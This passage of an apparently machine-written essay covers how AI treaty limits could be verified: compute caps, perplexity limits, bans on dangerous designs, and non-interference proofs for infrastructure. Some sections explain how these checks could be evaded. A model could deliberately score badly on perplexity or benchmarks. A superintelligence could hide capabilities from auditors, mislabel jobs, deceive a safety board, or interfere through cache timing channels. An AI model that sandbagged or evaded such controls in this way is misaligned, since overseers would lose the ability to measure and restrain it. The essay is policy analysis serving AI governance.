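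Each company would log every job with the GPU-hours it used (hours of work by one AI chip, converted to a common unit) and details such as the owner, the code and the data. People and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one example disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of computing and another 2% serves customers but feeds back into training, for a total of 66%. In the example with pacing, the total falls to 20%. In a summary posted the next day under the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay a runaway process of AI improving AI by about a year. They think that is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover.

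Companies already have some interest in such disclosures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power and says outside evaluators will monitor such figures.

Once every job has a label, compliance with the cap is as easy to prove as compliance with Article 1. Let *K* be the GPU-hours of the jobs labeled "capabilities" and *T* the GPU-hours of all jobs. A 15% cap then means that 100*K* ≤ 15*T*, and sum-check can establish both totals. But the proof doesn't check the labels, and a company that wants to do more capabilities research has an incentive to label it as something else. The cap also limits only the share of computing, so a company that doubled its total could double its capabilities research without exceeding the cap.

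Dean and Larsen count any computing that has some positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. They concede that this is hard to define crisply and that there are many edge cases, but they think the exact line matters little as long as nobody can get large gains in capability from computing on the permitted side. Since that depends on what people can find in the permitted jobs, they would have each disclosure describe perhaps thirty permitted projects, drawn at random in proportion to their computing. If a tenth of the permitted computing was really capabilities work, thirty draws would include some of it about 96% of the time, but if only a hundredth was, they would include some about a quarter of the time. Somebody would also have to recognize that work from its description. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that additional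 measures could hold the error to about 6%.

Westover and Sheffield (2026) make the fullest attempt at a definition in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want a definition under which cutting capabilities activities would slow AI progress, even if companies relabelled or rearranged their work to avoid the cuts. They also want reasonable experts to agree on how the definition classifies a given activity, even when those experts disagree about whether the activity helps capabilities. This second condition makes a definition usable as a predicate, but in exchange, Westover and Sheffield explicitly accept that theirs does not track which activities actually improve AI, because they consider that boundary too fuzzy. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research through.

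They point out that counting everything an AI company does would be a very simple definition that meets all their conditions. They reject it because it would leave companies no computing for safety research and would keep outsiders from using and learning about the models. If their own definition turned out to be too hard to apply, though, they would move partway toward the simpler one by no longer exempting some narrow kinds of safety research and product development.

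In an agreement with a superintelligence, there would be good reason to count all of the system's computing. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little computing as negligible, which is reasonable for companies whose research consists largely of experiments that use a lot of it. But a superintelligence might make a large advance by thinking about a problem for a few minutes, and it could do that thinking during a job labelled "customer service". Counting all computing removes the need for labels and makes the cap the same as Article 1.

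### Perplexity as a measure of capability

Under Article 2, no system may exceed capability level *K*. This requires a number that somebody can compute from a system, and ordinary descriptions of capability don't provide one. MIRI's draft, for example, defines a superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability nobody could safely test.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a measure of a language model's intelligence. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Pachocki argues that today's AI gets its intelligence mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On this view, a model that predicts text better is more intelligent in general.

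For a test text of *N* tokens, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token after seeing all the earlier ones. Then:

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

perplexity = e^loss

For example, if a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, meaning that it was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0. A cap on capability is therefore a lower bound on the loss, such as "the loss of this model on this text is at least *L*."

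According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. Pachocki, quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), predicts further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross the first one until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour to some concrete standard. One such milestone would be a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

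The limit on loss is in many ways a good predicate. It is definitely true or false once the parties fix the model, the text and the arithmetic. Computing the loss is a long but routine calculation that ends in a sum, so the prover could use sum-check and its extensions to prove the result.

Perplexity must be measured on text that the model has not seen in training. OpenAI and Anthropic each use some of their own unpublished code, so their figures are not comparable. Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each give the same short text a probability of 1/16, but one divides it into two tokens and the other into four. The first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2, although they predict the text equally well. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models would look closer to any limit than OpenAI's because they use more tokens per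 word.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside body could readily solve the first problem by putting together one test text for all companies. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens solves the second, and several OpenAI employees immediately replied that this adjustment would be easy.

### Equal loss and unequal capability

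A more serious difficulty is that loss is measured after pretraining, but the model goes on learning in a second stage, reinforcement learning. In this stage, developers reward outputs that score well, such as correct solutions to scientific problems. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, discusses loss in a reply on the company's behalf, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls it an excellent research tool but gives this difficulty as one of the drawbacks of using it as a limit.

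He compared loss with an index of general ability that Anthropic uses internally. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on his post, gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 140 |
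| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by more than 15 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3. A treaty that required a loss of at least 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two.

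The same thing happened over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason at length before they answer, so a limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have done little to stop it.

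In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much capability rises when perplexity stays fixed, using 19 reasoning models with published weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured capability with Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and adjusted perplexity for differences in tokens. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best models with published weights. On these figures, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the pace of progress, since 52% of it would continue (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The results were similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text.

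Ivanov questions how well the estimate applies to the leading companies' models, especially under a cap. The models he studied date from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, developers would put that effort into reinforcement learning instead, and the remaining progress might well speed up. Kaplan expects this shift and thinks it could be the more dangerous path. Larsen, Lifland and Westover find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still more capable systems.

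### Scoring badly on purpose

Larsen and colleagues also object to the formula itself. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. If such a token occurs even once in the test text, the sum includes the logarithm of zero, so the loss and the perplexity are both infinite. The model then satisfies every possible limit, but it may still be extremely capable, since hardly any task depends on the letter Z.

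An auditor would notice an infinite score, as they acknowledge, but milder versions are easy to construct. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and a company alters its model to give each of these tokens a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ instead of zero. The average loss would rise by about 0.1. A model with a true loss of 0.68, inside the range where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities, would score 0.78 and look weaker than the first OpenAI models that solved open problems in mathematics. The company could remove the alteration at any time.

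A cap on capability rewards bad results, so a model that fails a hard problem may have failed deliberately. The parties to Article 2 want to know whether any modest change to the model would make it predict much better. They could state this exactly: "No modification that takes at most 300 bits to describe, and at most a given amount of computing to apply, brings the loss below *L*." By Shamir's theorem, such a claim has an interactive proof in principle, but nobody knows a general way for the prover to avoid examining up to 2³⁰⁰ modifications.

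Larsen, Lifland and Westover suggest using outside auditors instead of a proof. The auditors would read the training code and data, and might train the model further to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden. If the extra training lowers the loss sharply, the auditors have found a breach. If it doesn't, they have some evidence of compliance, but this evidence is weaker the more the developer's knowledge of how to hide abilities exceeds the auditors' knowledge of how to find them.

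Auditors also have to decide what counts as cheating, which can be unclear even when they know all the facts. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, and such a model may do worse at predicting the next token for legitimate technical reasons. The company might also change how it divides text into tokens, or add training data that happens to worsen the score in a way that is hard to undo. Deciding whether any of this is cheating requires the kind of judgement that Article 7 of the sample agreement gives to a human panel.

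Another answer is to use several measures together. Pachocki himself spoke of "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside evaluators working inside the companies. Formally, the parties would join several predicates with "and". Both GPT-4.5 and o3 would have broken a rule requiring a loss of at least 0.89 and a score of at most 140 on Anthropic's index, whereas only GPT-4.5 would have broken the limit on loss alone. To evade such a rule, a developer would have to fool every measure at once. This is harder than fooling one, but not by as much as the number of measures suggests, because a model can also deliberately give wrong answers on a benchmark.

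The defenders' third answer is that the limit can be amended. Larsen and his co-authors see a limit on perplexity as a first standard that the parties could improve whenever someone found a way around it, and they expect people to notice the worst abuses. They support the proposal even as it stands, provided that a reasonable third party applies it, because an incomplete limit would still slow development and could be the basis for better ones. Davidmanheim also thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, but insists that a rule about pretraining alone can never be enough.

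Amending a cap works only if there is time to do it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover warn that companies under a cap would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If a company then broke the cap, or the parties relaxed it, that company could quickly make up most of the progress it had forgone. The three would therefore also limit research into pretraining methods, which again requires defining that research. If the other party is a superintelligence and changes need both sides' consent, the system can refuse to close a loophole that benefits it. People would have to secure the right to change the measure and the limit on their own before the agreement began, and the system would have to accept a cap without knowing its future value.

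## Bans on building particular things

Article 3 of the sample agreement forbids the system from building anything on a prohibited list, or anything that does the same job as a listed item. Proving that an item is not on the list is nearly as easy as proving a total, but proving that it does not do the same job as a listed item is much harder, because somebody first has to define the job exactly. The article would be nearly worthless without the ban on equivalents, since a designer can often change a listed item slightly and get an unlisted one that works just as well.

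### Matching against a list

Suppose the record is a log with an exact description of everything the system has built. The first half of Article 3 then becomes the predicate "no description in the log is on the list". For a long log, the two sides can turn this into a sum by comparing every log entry with every list entry and scoring 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A billion log entries and a thousand list entries give a trillion scores, and the system has complied if they add up to 0. The sum-check protocol can prove that total. With 2⁶¹ − 1 as the modulus, a nonzero total cannot wrap around to 0, because it is at most a trillion.

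This works only if the same thing always gets the same description. One chemical can have a dozen trade names, so the parties need a standard way of naming things before they can compare anything.

An exact match is also too narrow. If the list contains a program that opens the dam, adding an instruction that does nothing produces a different program, which the ban doesn't cover. The drafters could extend the ban to any program that shares at least 90% of its instructions with a listed one. A computer can check that condition too, but it measures how similar the programs' instructions are, not whether they do the same thing. The ban could miss a version in another programming language that shares no instructions with the original but still opens the dam. It could also cover a copy in which one changed instruction keeps the dam from opening.

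By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide whether a program does the same job as a listed one, although a builder may be able to prove that a particular program does not. Nobody can even list all the situations in which someone might use a physical object. A single demonstration can show that a device can open a dam, but showing that it can't would require ruling out every way of using it, including in combination with other devices.

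### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a list with a broader definition. Its three schedules name toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients for making them. Schedule 1 lists chemicals with hardly any peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. Schedule 3 lists chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics. Some entries cover a family of compounds by describing the structure they share.

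The schedules determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check, but they do not define a chemical weapon. The definition is known as the general purpose criterion. Under it, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and the type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. In logical form:

weapon = toxic **and not** (permitted purpose **and** consistent type and quantity)

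A proof can cover limits set by the schedules, such as the rule that a state may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, which is the same kind of limit as Article 1. It can also cover other quantities, once the parties agree how much of a chemical each purpose requires. Suppose a waterworks uses 20 tonnes of chlorine a year. If it has 2,000 tonnes in store, an inspector can show a breach without knowing what the owner plans, because the excess alone makes the chlorine count as a weapon. If it has 20 tonnes, the quantity is consistent with treating water, but the owner might still intend to use the chlorine as a weapon. Because stock records don't include intentions, a proof about stocks can expose some breaches but can never establish full compliance.

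The drafters had good reasons to want both the schedules and the general purpose criterion. Chlorine is not on any schedule, and listing it would have subjected a vast number of ordinary plants to declarations and inspections. But armies used it as a weapon in the First World War, and attackers used it again in the Syrian civil war. The criterion forbids that use without forbidding water treatment. It also covers weapons that are not yet on the schedules. It already outlawed Novichok nerve agents as weapons when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, although states did not agree to list them until the next year.

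A ban that defines prohibited items by their purpose, without listing them, gives inspectors little to count. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 relies on purposes and quantities alone, and its members have never agreed on a way to verify it. Counting is less informative for things that can multiply, because a single copy of a microbe or a computer program may be enough to produce more.

### Screening DNA orders

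Companies that make DNA to order already enforce something like Article 3. Laboratories send them sequences, many of which are instructions for building proteins, and software compares each order with a list of sequences of known concern. The companies want to stop dangerous functions, and they use similarity to the listed sequences as a proxy. This works well for natural proteins, because those with similar sequences usually have similar functions. It works less well for proteins designed with AI, which can have unfamiliar sequences but may work much like known proteins.

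In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used open-source AI to create variants of known dangerous proteins. They created more than 75,000, according to heise online's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*. When they ran the sequences through four commercial screening systems, thousands went undetected. After the researchers and the industry updated the software, the systems on average detected about 97% of the variants most likely to work like the original protein.

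The update was a large improvement, and *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the study, concludes that software can flag proteins of concern even after AI has altered their sequences. But the 97% rate is for variants that Wittmann and colleagues judged "more likely to retain" the original function, so it relies on predicted function. It is also an average over a fixed set of test cases, so it is much less informative about a superintelligence, which could search for the exceptions, than about ordinary customers, who are not looking for them.

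The software also starts from known proteins. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, a British organization that supplies journalists with scientists' reactions, an expert called predicting dangerous proteins that do not yet exist a significant future challenge. A new protein could do the same job as a listed one without being a variant of it. The second half of Article 3 would forbid such a protein, but no comparison with the list would reveal it.

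Screening also depends on customers and companies taking part. In October 2025, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security counted more than 30 leading providers that had voluntarily committed to screening, but argued that voluntary standards could not replace federal ones. A laboratory with its own synthesis machine does not need to order from a provider. In the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans, who co-wrote the study, recommends several layers of control, including checks on who buys the machines.

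### Provable contracts

Another approach is to build the check into the machine. Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a general method for this in 2023, called provable contracts. Omohundro's *Regulating AGI* describes a provable contract as a set of rules written in a formal language such as Lean and enforced by secure hardware or a blockchain. An AI that wants a machine to do something submits the proposed action with a proof that the action obeys the rules. The contract's software checks the proof, and the machine acts if and only if the proof is valid.

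Tegmark wants such systems to make harm physically impossible, because even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics. One proposed example is a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make dangerous sequences.

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proving a sequence harmless would require an exact definition of harm and a model of everything the sequence might do in a human body. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, exceptionally simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and some harm takes years to appear. Dickson adds that a valid proof about a machine's design does not show that the physical machine matches the design. Somebody would have to inspect the machine, perhaps down to its circuits.

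A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* favours proofs about software but describes a limit to their usefulness. A program can be proved never to run two motors in opposite directions at once, because that rule concerns only the program's own behaviour. Stating a rule that the program must never trigger an unknown flaw in any database server on the internet would require describing every such server and every way of disrupting it. The commenter thinks such a rule would be much harder to state for DNA, because people know far less about biology than about software.

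Omohundro replies that he never proposed an automatic test for harmful DNA. He agrees that nobody can write one yet, and concludes that the rules should be very conservative. A safety board could digitally sign the sequences it considers safe, and the machine would make only signed sequences. Sensors would erase the machine's secret keys if they detected an attempt to tamper with it.

Dickson and Omohundro are therefore defending claims about two different predicates:

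- **Harmless:** the sequence will not hurt anyone, however people use it.
- **Approved:** the safety board has signed the sequence.

Dickson is right that nobody can state the condition for "harmless" exactly, but as Omohundro says, a machine can check whether a sequence is "approved". Proving that the machine never makes an unapproved sequence requires no biology. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, argues that such proofs only move the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model behind them is accurate.

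Moving the problem can still help, because the board can take months to review a sequence, whereas a machine has to respond to each order quickly. The proof also ensures that nobody can talk the machine into an exception. But a superintelligence could design a sequence that deceives the board, and a valid signature would not reveal this. Most digital signatures are also secure only against parties with limited computing power. Storing the approved list inside the machine would avoid that weakness, but every update would then need a secure procedure.

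### Rules written for honest designers

Omohundro would extend the method to other kinds of engineering. Engineers already have detailed rules for safe bridges, and he suggests translating them into Lean. A designer could then prove that a bridge design follows the rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer.

Another participant in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* answers that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. This is a serious problem for any treaty that borrows existing safety standards. Even a standard with an excellent record may fail against a designer who looks for its gaps, because almost none of the designers who used it before were looking for them.

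Omohundro accepts that today's engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. He proposes defining a class of attackers and proving that nothing they can do will break the system. This is a stronger guarantee than compliance with a rule book, but it covers only the attacks in the definition. Another commenter gives the example of a ship's power supply. Power sources never fail on a circuit diagram, so a proof based on the diagram is easy but nearly worthless, while a proof based on the physics of every component would be impossibly long. The proof therefore needs a level of detail between the two, and an attacker may find a weakness in the details it leaves out.

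A contract built into a machine also does not constrain machines that lack one. When a commenter suggests that an AI could set up its own factories underground or in space, Omohundro calls the problem "potentially huge" and says that his long-term designs require all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure. He hopes that sensor networks could help achieve this, if each party had proof that the sensors would transmit only when they detected a specified situation. Under Article 3, such sensors might make the log of built items more complete.

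### Permitting only what comes with a proof

A list of prohibited designs permits anything its drafters failed to think of. Omohundro would instead put the burden of proof on the builder, as with programs that may run only if they come with a proof of safety. The simplest such rule permits only designs on an approved list. A more flexible rule permits any design that comes with a proof of a stated property. For small machines, the property might be "stores less than 100 joules of energy and contains no transmitter". This is precise enough to prove about a design, and the drafters don't have to define "dangerous".

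Requiring designs to have a particular property also forbids harmless designs that lack it. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 designs, of which 10 are dangerous. A prohibited list that catches six of the dangerous ones lets four through and forbids nothing useful. Requiring a strict property might admit 300 designs, all harmless, but forbid the other 690 harmless ones. The list is the better rule if the worst any design could do is start a kitchen fire, but if one of the four could kill millions, most people would accept the loss of the 690. The list does even worse if the system chooses what to propose, because the system can propose more designs of the kind that the list misses.

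The forbidden designs would include much of what people want from a superintelligence. A new vaccine, for example, would not yet be on any approved list, and nobody can write "this vaccine will help patients and not harm them" as a property of its sequence. A formal rule is much better suited to addition, which has an exact definition, than to good translation or good teaching, which have none. Tegmark describes a small demonstration in which researchers trained a neural network to add binary numbers, used an automatic method to extract its algorithm as ordinary code, and proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly.

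Accepting weaker evidence than proof would allow more useful things to be built. Tegmark thinks that the law should prohibit artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in all areas) unless it has provable safety bounds or at least quantitative ones, just as it prohibits selling drugs without figures for their side effects. Drug regulators permit only what someone has shown to be safe enough, but they rely mostly on trials for evidence. Omohundro points out that test results predict later failures only if later use resembles the tests, and that an adversary looks for the unusual cases. A vaccine from a superintelligence could pass an honest trial and still contain a defect that the trial was too short to reveal. People who badly needed the vaccine might reasonably accept that risk without a proof of safety.

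A property that makes machines permissible should also hold when they are combined. Two machines that each store 90 joules meet the limit of 100 joules, but bolted together they store 180. The drafters can require a new proof for every assembly, which works if they can define when two things count as assembled. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles a similar problem by covering precursors as well as finished agents.

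### Banning traits of AI systems

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress, would apply this kind of ban to AI itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. Their summary, also titled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that meets either of two conditions. The first is that it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify it to do so. The second is that it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

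Both definitions concern what a system can do, so they share the difficulties of the second half of Article 3. The words "easily be modified" also require a claim about every easy modification. A cap on capability requires the same kind of claim, which is why hidden abilities are so hard to exclude under one.

The bill therefore also bans possible precursors to superintelligence. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill defines a "precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

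Reason objects that AI companies already have such systems. The bill's sponsors wrote in their press release that current models can hack into computers in this way and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The article also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were recently improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's own contribution to research. It concedes that people could debate whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but notes that "automate" has no such qualifier.

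The objection is strong as a reading of the text, though we can't tell from a press release how a court would interpret "automate". It may also matter less to the sponsors than to their critics. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill would in any case pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules, and would then require federal approval before such systems were deployed. This rule permits only what officials have approved, and it relies on their judgement rather than a proof. Cappelletti also reports that the bill has little chance in the current Congress, but that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, so developers would need to know in advance which systems it covers.

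Better drafting could remove some of the uncertainty. "Greatly accelerate" is vague in the way "tall" is, so Congress could replace it with a number, such as "makes AI research at least five times as fast as it would be without the system". A doubling would then fall clearly below the limit. But to apply the rule, somebody would have to estimate how fast research would have gone without the system, which no log records.

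## Non-interference with human systems

Article 4 of the sample agreement forbids the system to interfere with human-run infrastructure. Like a rule against "greatly accelerating" research, it depends on what would have happened without the system. Anyone with a full description of a computer can work out exactly what it would have done without the system's commands, but nobody can do this for a power grid or a railway.

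### Deleting one party's actions

In 1982, the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave "non-interference" an exact meaning for computers that several parties share. An AI does not interfere with people if deleting all its actions from any history would leave what people observe unchanged. In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, Rushby (1992) restates the definition in a later notation. For a machine shared by people and one AI, it comes to this:

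output(run(*s*₀, *α*), *a*) = output(run(*s*₀, purge(*α*)), *a*)

- *s*₀ is the state in which the machine starts.
- *α* is any sequence of actions by people and the AI, in order.
- purge(*α*) is the same sequence without the AI's actions.
- run(*s*₀, *α*) is the state that the machine reaches after carrying out *α*.
- *a* is an action by a person, such as pressing a button to read a display.
- output(*s*, *a*) is what the machine shows in response to *a* when it is in state *s*.

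The equation must hold for every *α* and every *a*.

Suppose a dam's control computer keeps a queue of repair jobs. An engineer files a job, the AI files another, and the engineer asks how many are waiting. The computer shows 2. Without the AI's action it would have shown 1, so the AI has interfered. If the computer kept separate queues for engineers and the AI, and showed engineers only the engineers' queue, it would show 1 whether or not the AI filed a job.

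Nothing in the first run is wrong by itself, because a second engineer could have filed the other job. An inspector can detect the breach only by comparing that run with another, so non-interference is a hyperproperty.

*Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (2013) gives an equivalent form of the definition, in which any two histories with the same human actions must look the same to people. This lets an inspector compare a run in which the AI files three jobs with one in which it files fifty, without having to imagine a world with no AI.

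People and the AI can act any number of times in any order, so there are infinitely many histories to compare. Goguen and Meseguer later showed how to avoid this with a result known as the unwinding theorem. In Rushby's version, the prover first defines when two states of the machine are "alike" for people. In the dam example, states with the same engineers' queue would be alike. Three conditions on single steps are then enough:

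1. In two states that are alike, the same human action gets the same output.
2. If the same action happens in two states that are alike, the states that follow are alike.
3. An action by the AI leads to a state that is like the one before it.

If all three hold, the AI's actions can never affect people, however long the history. A verifier therefore has to check only individual steps.

### What the seL4 proof covers

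Researchers have proved a property of this kind for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. seL4 can divide a computer into partitions and let information pass between them only where its configuration allows. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) reports that manufacturers already use the kernel in electric cars and uncrewed aircraft.

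The proof covers all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, who describe it in an earlier paper also titled *seL4*, assumed that all programs running on the kernel were malicious and working together. Suppose people's software has one partition, the AI has another, and the configuration allows nothing to pass from the AI's partition to people's. The proof shows that if two runs differ only in the initial contents of the AI's partition, people's partition will have the same contents in both runs after any number of steps.

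This property, nonleakage, is slightly weaker than Goguen and Meseguer's. The kernel runs the partitions on a fixed schedule that is open to every program, so people's software can detect that the AI has had its turn. Deleting the AI's turns would upset the schedule, so the proof instead varies what the AI does during them.

Murray and colleagues spent about 51 person-months on their proof, on top of roughly 25 person-years for an earlier proof that the code does what its specification requires. The work exposed channels that surprised even people who had used seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object only when no references to it remain, so one partition could learn from a deletion whether another still held a reference. The researchers closed this channel by requiring an extra reference that no partition can delete.

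Every such proof has assumptions, and the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them. The hardware must work correctly, and so must about 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code. Devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or well behaved. The foundation also lists one assumption it knows to be false, that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. The guarantee therefore holds only for channels in the model.

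Timing is the main channel left out. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which programs often share. Sison's slides *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (2026) explain how one program can tell which memory another has used by timing its own access. The kernel can prevent this by dividing some caches between programs, clearing the others whenever it switches programs, and waiting a fixed time before the next program starts. Sison's team was still working on a proof of this in June 2026. The missing proof matters to Article 4 because an AI could slow down the software that controls a grid by repeatedly filling a shared cache, without changing any of that software's data.

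Heiser adds that the proofs cover only single-core computers and guarantee nothing if somebody can make the hardware malfunction. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads parts of memory so rapidly that neighbouring bits change. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, version 17.0.0 of the kernel fixed security-relevant faults in code outside the proofs, several of which Anthropic had reported.

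The seL4 proof is strong evidence that people can state and prove non-interference for a real computer. The proof relies on assumptions, but each is specific enough for an engineer to inspect, which is much easier than searching thousands of lines of code for an unknown leak.

### A shared power grid

Suppose an AI and a town buy electricity from the same grid. The price is 2 plus a tenth of the total load in megawatts. The town uses 80 megawatts, so without the AI the price would be 10. The AI uses another 10 megawatts, which raises the price to 11. Deleting the AI's purchases would change what people pay, so the AI has violated the strict predicate. But nobody would call this interference, since a new factory would raise the price in the same way.

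The simplest repair is a tolerance, such as "the system's effect on the price is at most 1." The AI then complies exactly. However, small effects can add up to large ones if the drafters choose the wrong comparison:

- If the limit applies to each purchase separately, the AI can make 50 purchases of 10 megawatts and raise the price from 10 to 60.
- If the parties compare each month's price with the previous month's, the AI can raise it by 1 a month, or 12 in a year.
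- If 50 copies of the AI each use 10 megawatts and an inspector deletes only one copy's purchases at a time, every copy passes, although together they have raised the price by 50.

The drafters can prevent all three by deleting every purchase made by any copy since the agreement began. This limits the AI's effect only on the price of electricity. An AI that raised the prices of electricity, water, food and transport by 10% each could stay within a separate tolerance for each price while substantially raising the cost of living, so the parties would also need to limit the total increase.

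A tolerance also makes the proof harder. The unwinding theorem requires that if one state is like a second, and the second is like a third, then the first is like the third. "Within 1 of each other" does not have this property. A price of 10 is within 1 of 11, and 11 of 12, but 10 and 12 differ by 2. After a thousand steps the difference could be 1,000, so the prover must also show how far differences can grow.

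Another repair is to list the permitted channels. Article 4 could allow the AI to affect people's systems only by buying electricity on the market. The rise to 11 would then be permitted, but a command to a substation would be a breach even if the price stayed the same. Some such list is necessary in any case, because any answer the AI gave to a question would change what people observe and so violate the strict predicate.

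Rushby studied rules of this kind. In one of his examples, a message may travel from a secure computer to a public network only through an encryption device, though its address may bypass the device. Even this rule was hard to formalize. Goguen and Meseguer's first method for such rules was wrong, and Rushby argues that a theorem in a later, better treatment was wrong too. He had a computer check his own proof. He also points out that specifying what the encryption device must do is a separate problem. Similarly, a rule that limits an AI to one permitted channel into a market doesn't specify what the AI may do through that channel. The AI could raise the price to 100 by buying 900 megawatts through it.

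Adding a cap of 10 megawatts solves that, and the cap is as easy to verify as Article 1. The two rules together can still fail on a cold evening when the grid has only 5 megawatts to spare and a permitted load of 10 causes a blackout. The drafters could make the cap depend on spare capacity, but they would have to anticipate this case and every other in which a normal purchase does damage.

A more general repair would limit how much influence can pass through a channel, measured in bits. If the AI can only choose between a price of 10 and a price of 11 each hour, it sends people at most one bit an hour, or 8,760 bits a year, which is about 1,100 characters of text. But the number of bits is a poor guide to importance, because one bit is enough to decide whether a dam opens. And if the AI always uses 900 megawatts, people would pay 100 instead of 10, but the AI would send no bits, because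 an observer who knows how much it uses learns nothing new from the price.

### Boundaries as Markov blankets

Most infrastructure has no complete list of channels. An AI could affect a power station through its cables, cooling water, suppliers or staff. Some AI safety researchers have therefore looked for a general definition of the boundary around a person or organization, so that a rule could forbid crossing it.

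In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch divides the whole world into four parts. For a grid's control room, they might be:

- *V*, the inside: the operators and their software
- *P*, the passive boundary, through which the world affects the inside: meters and incoming calls
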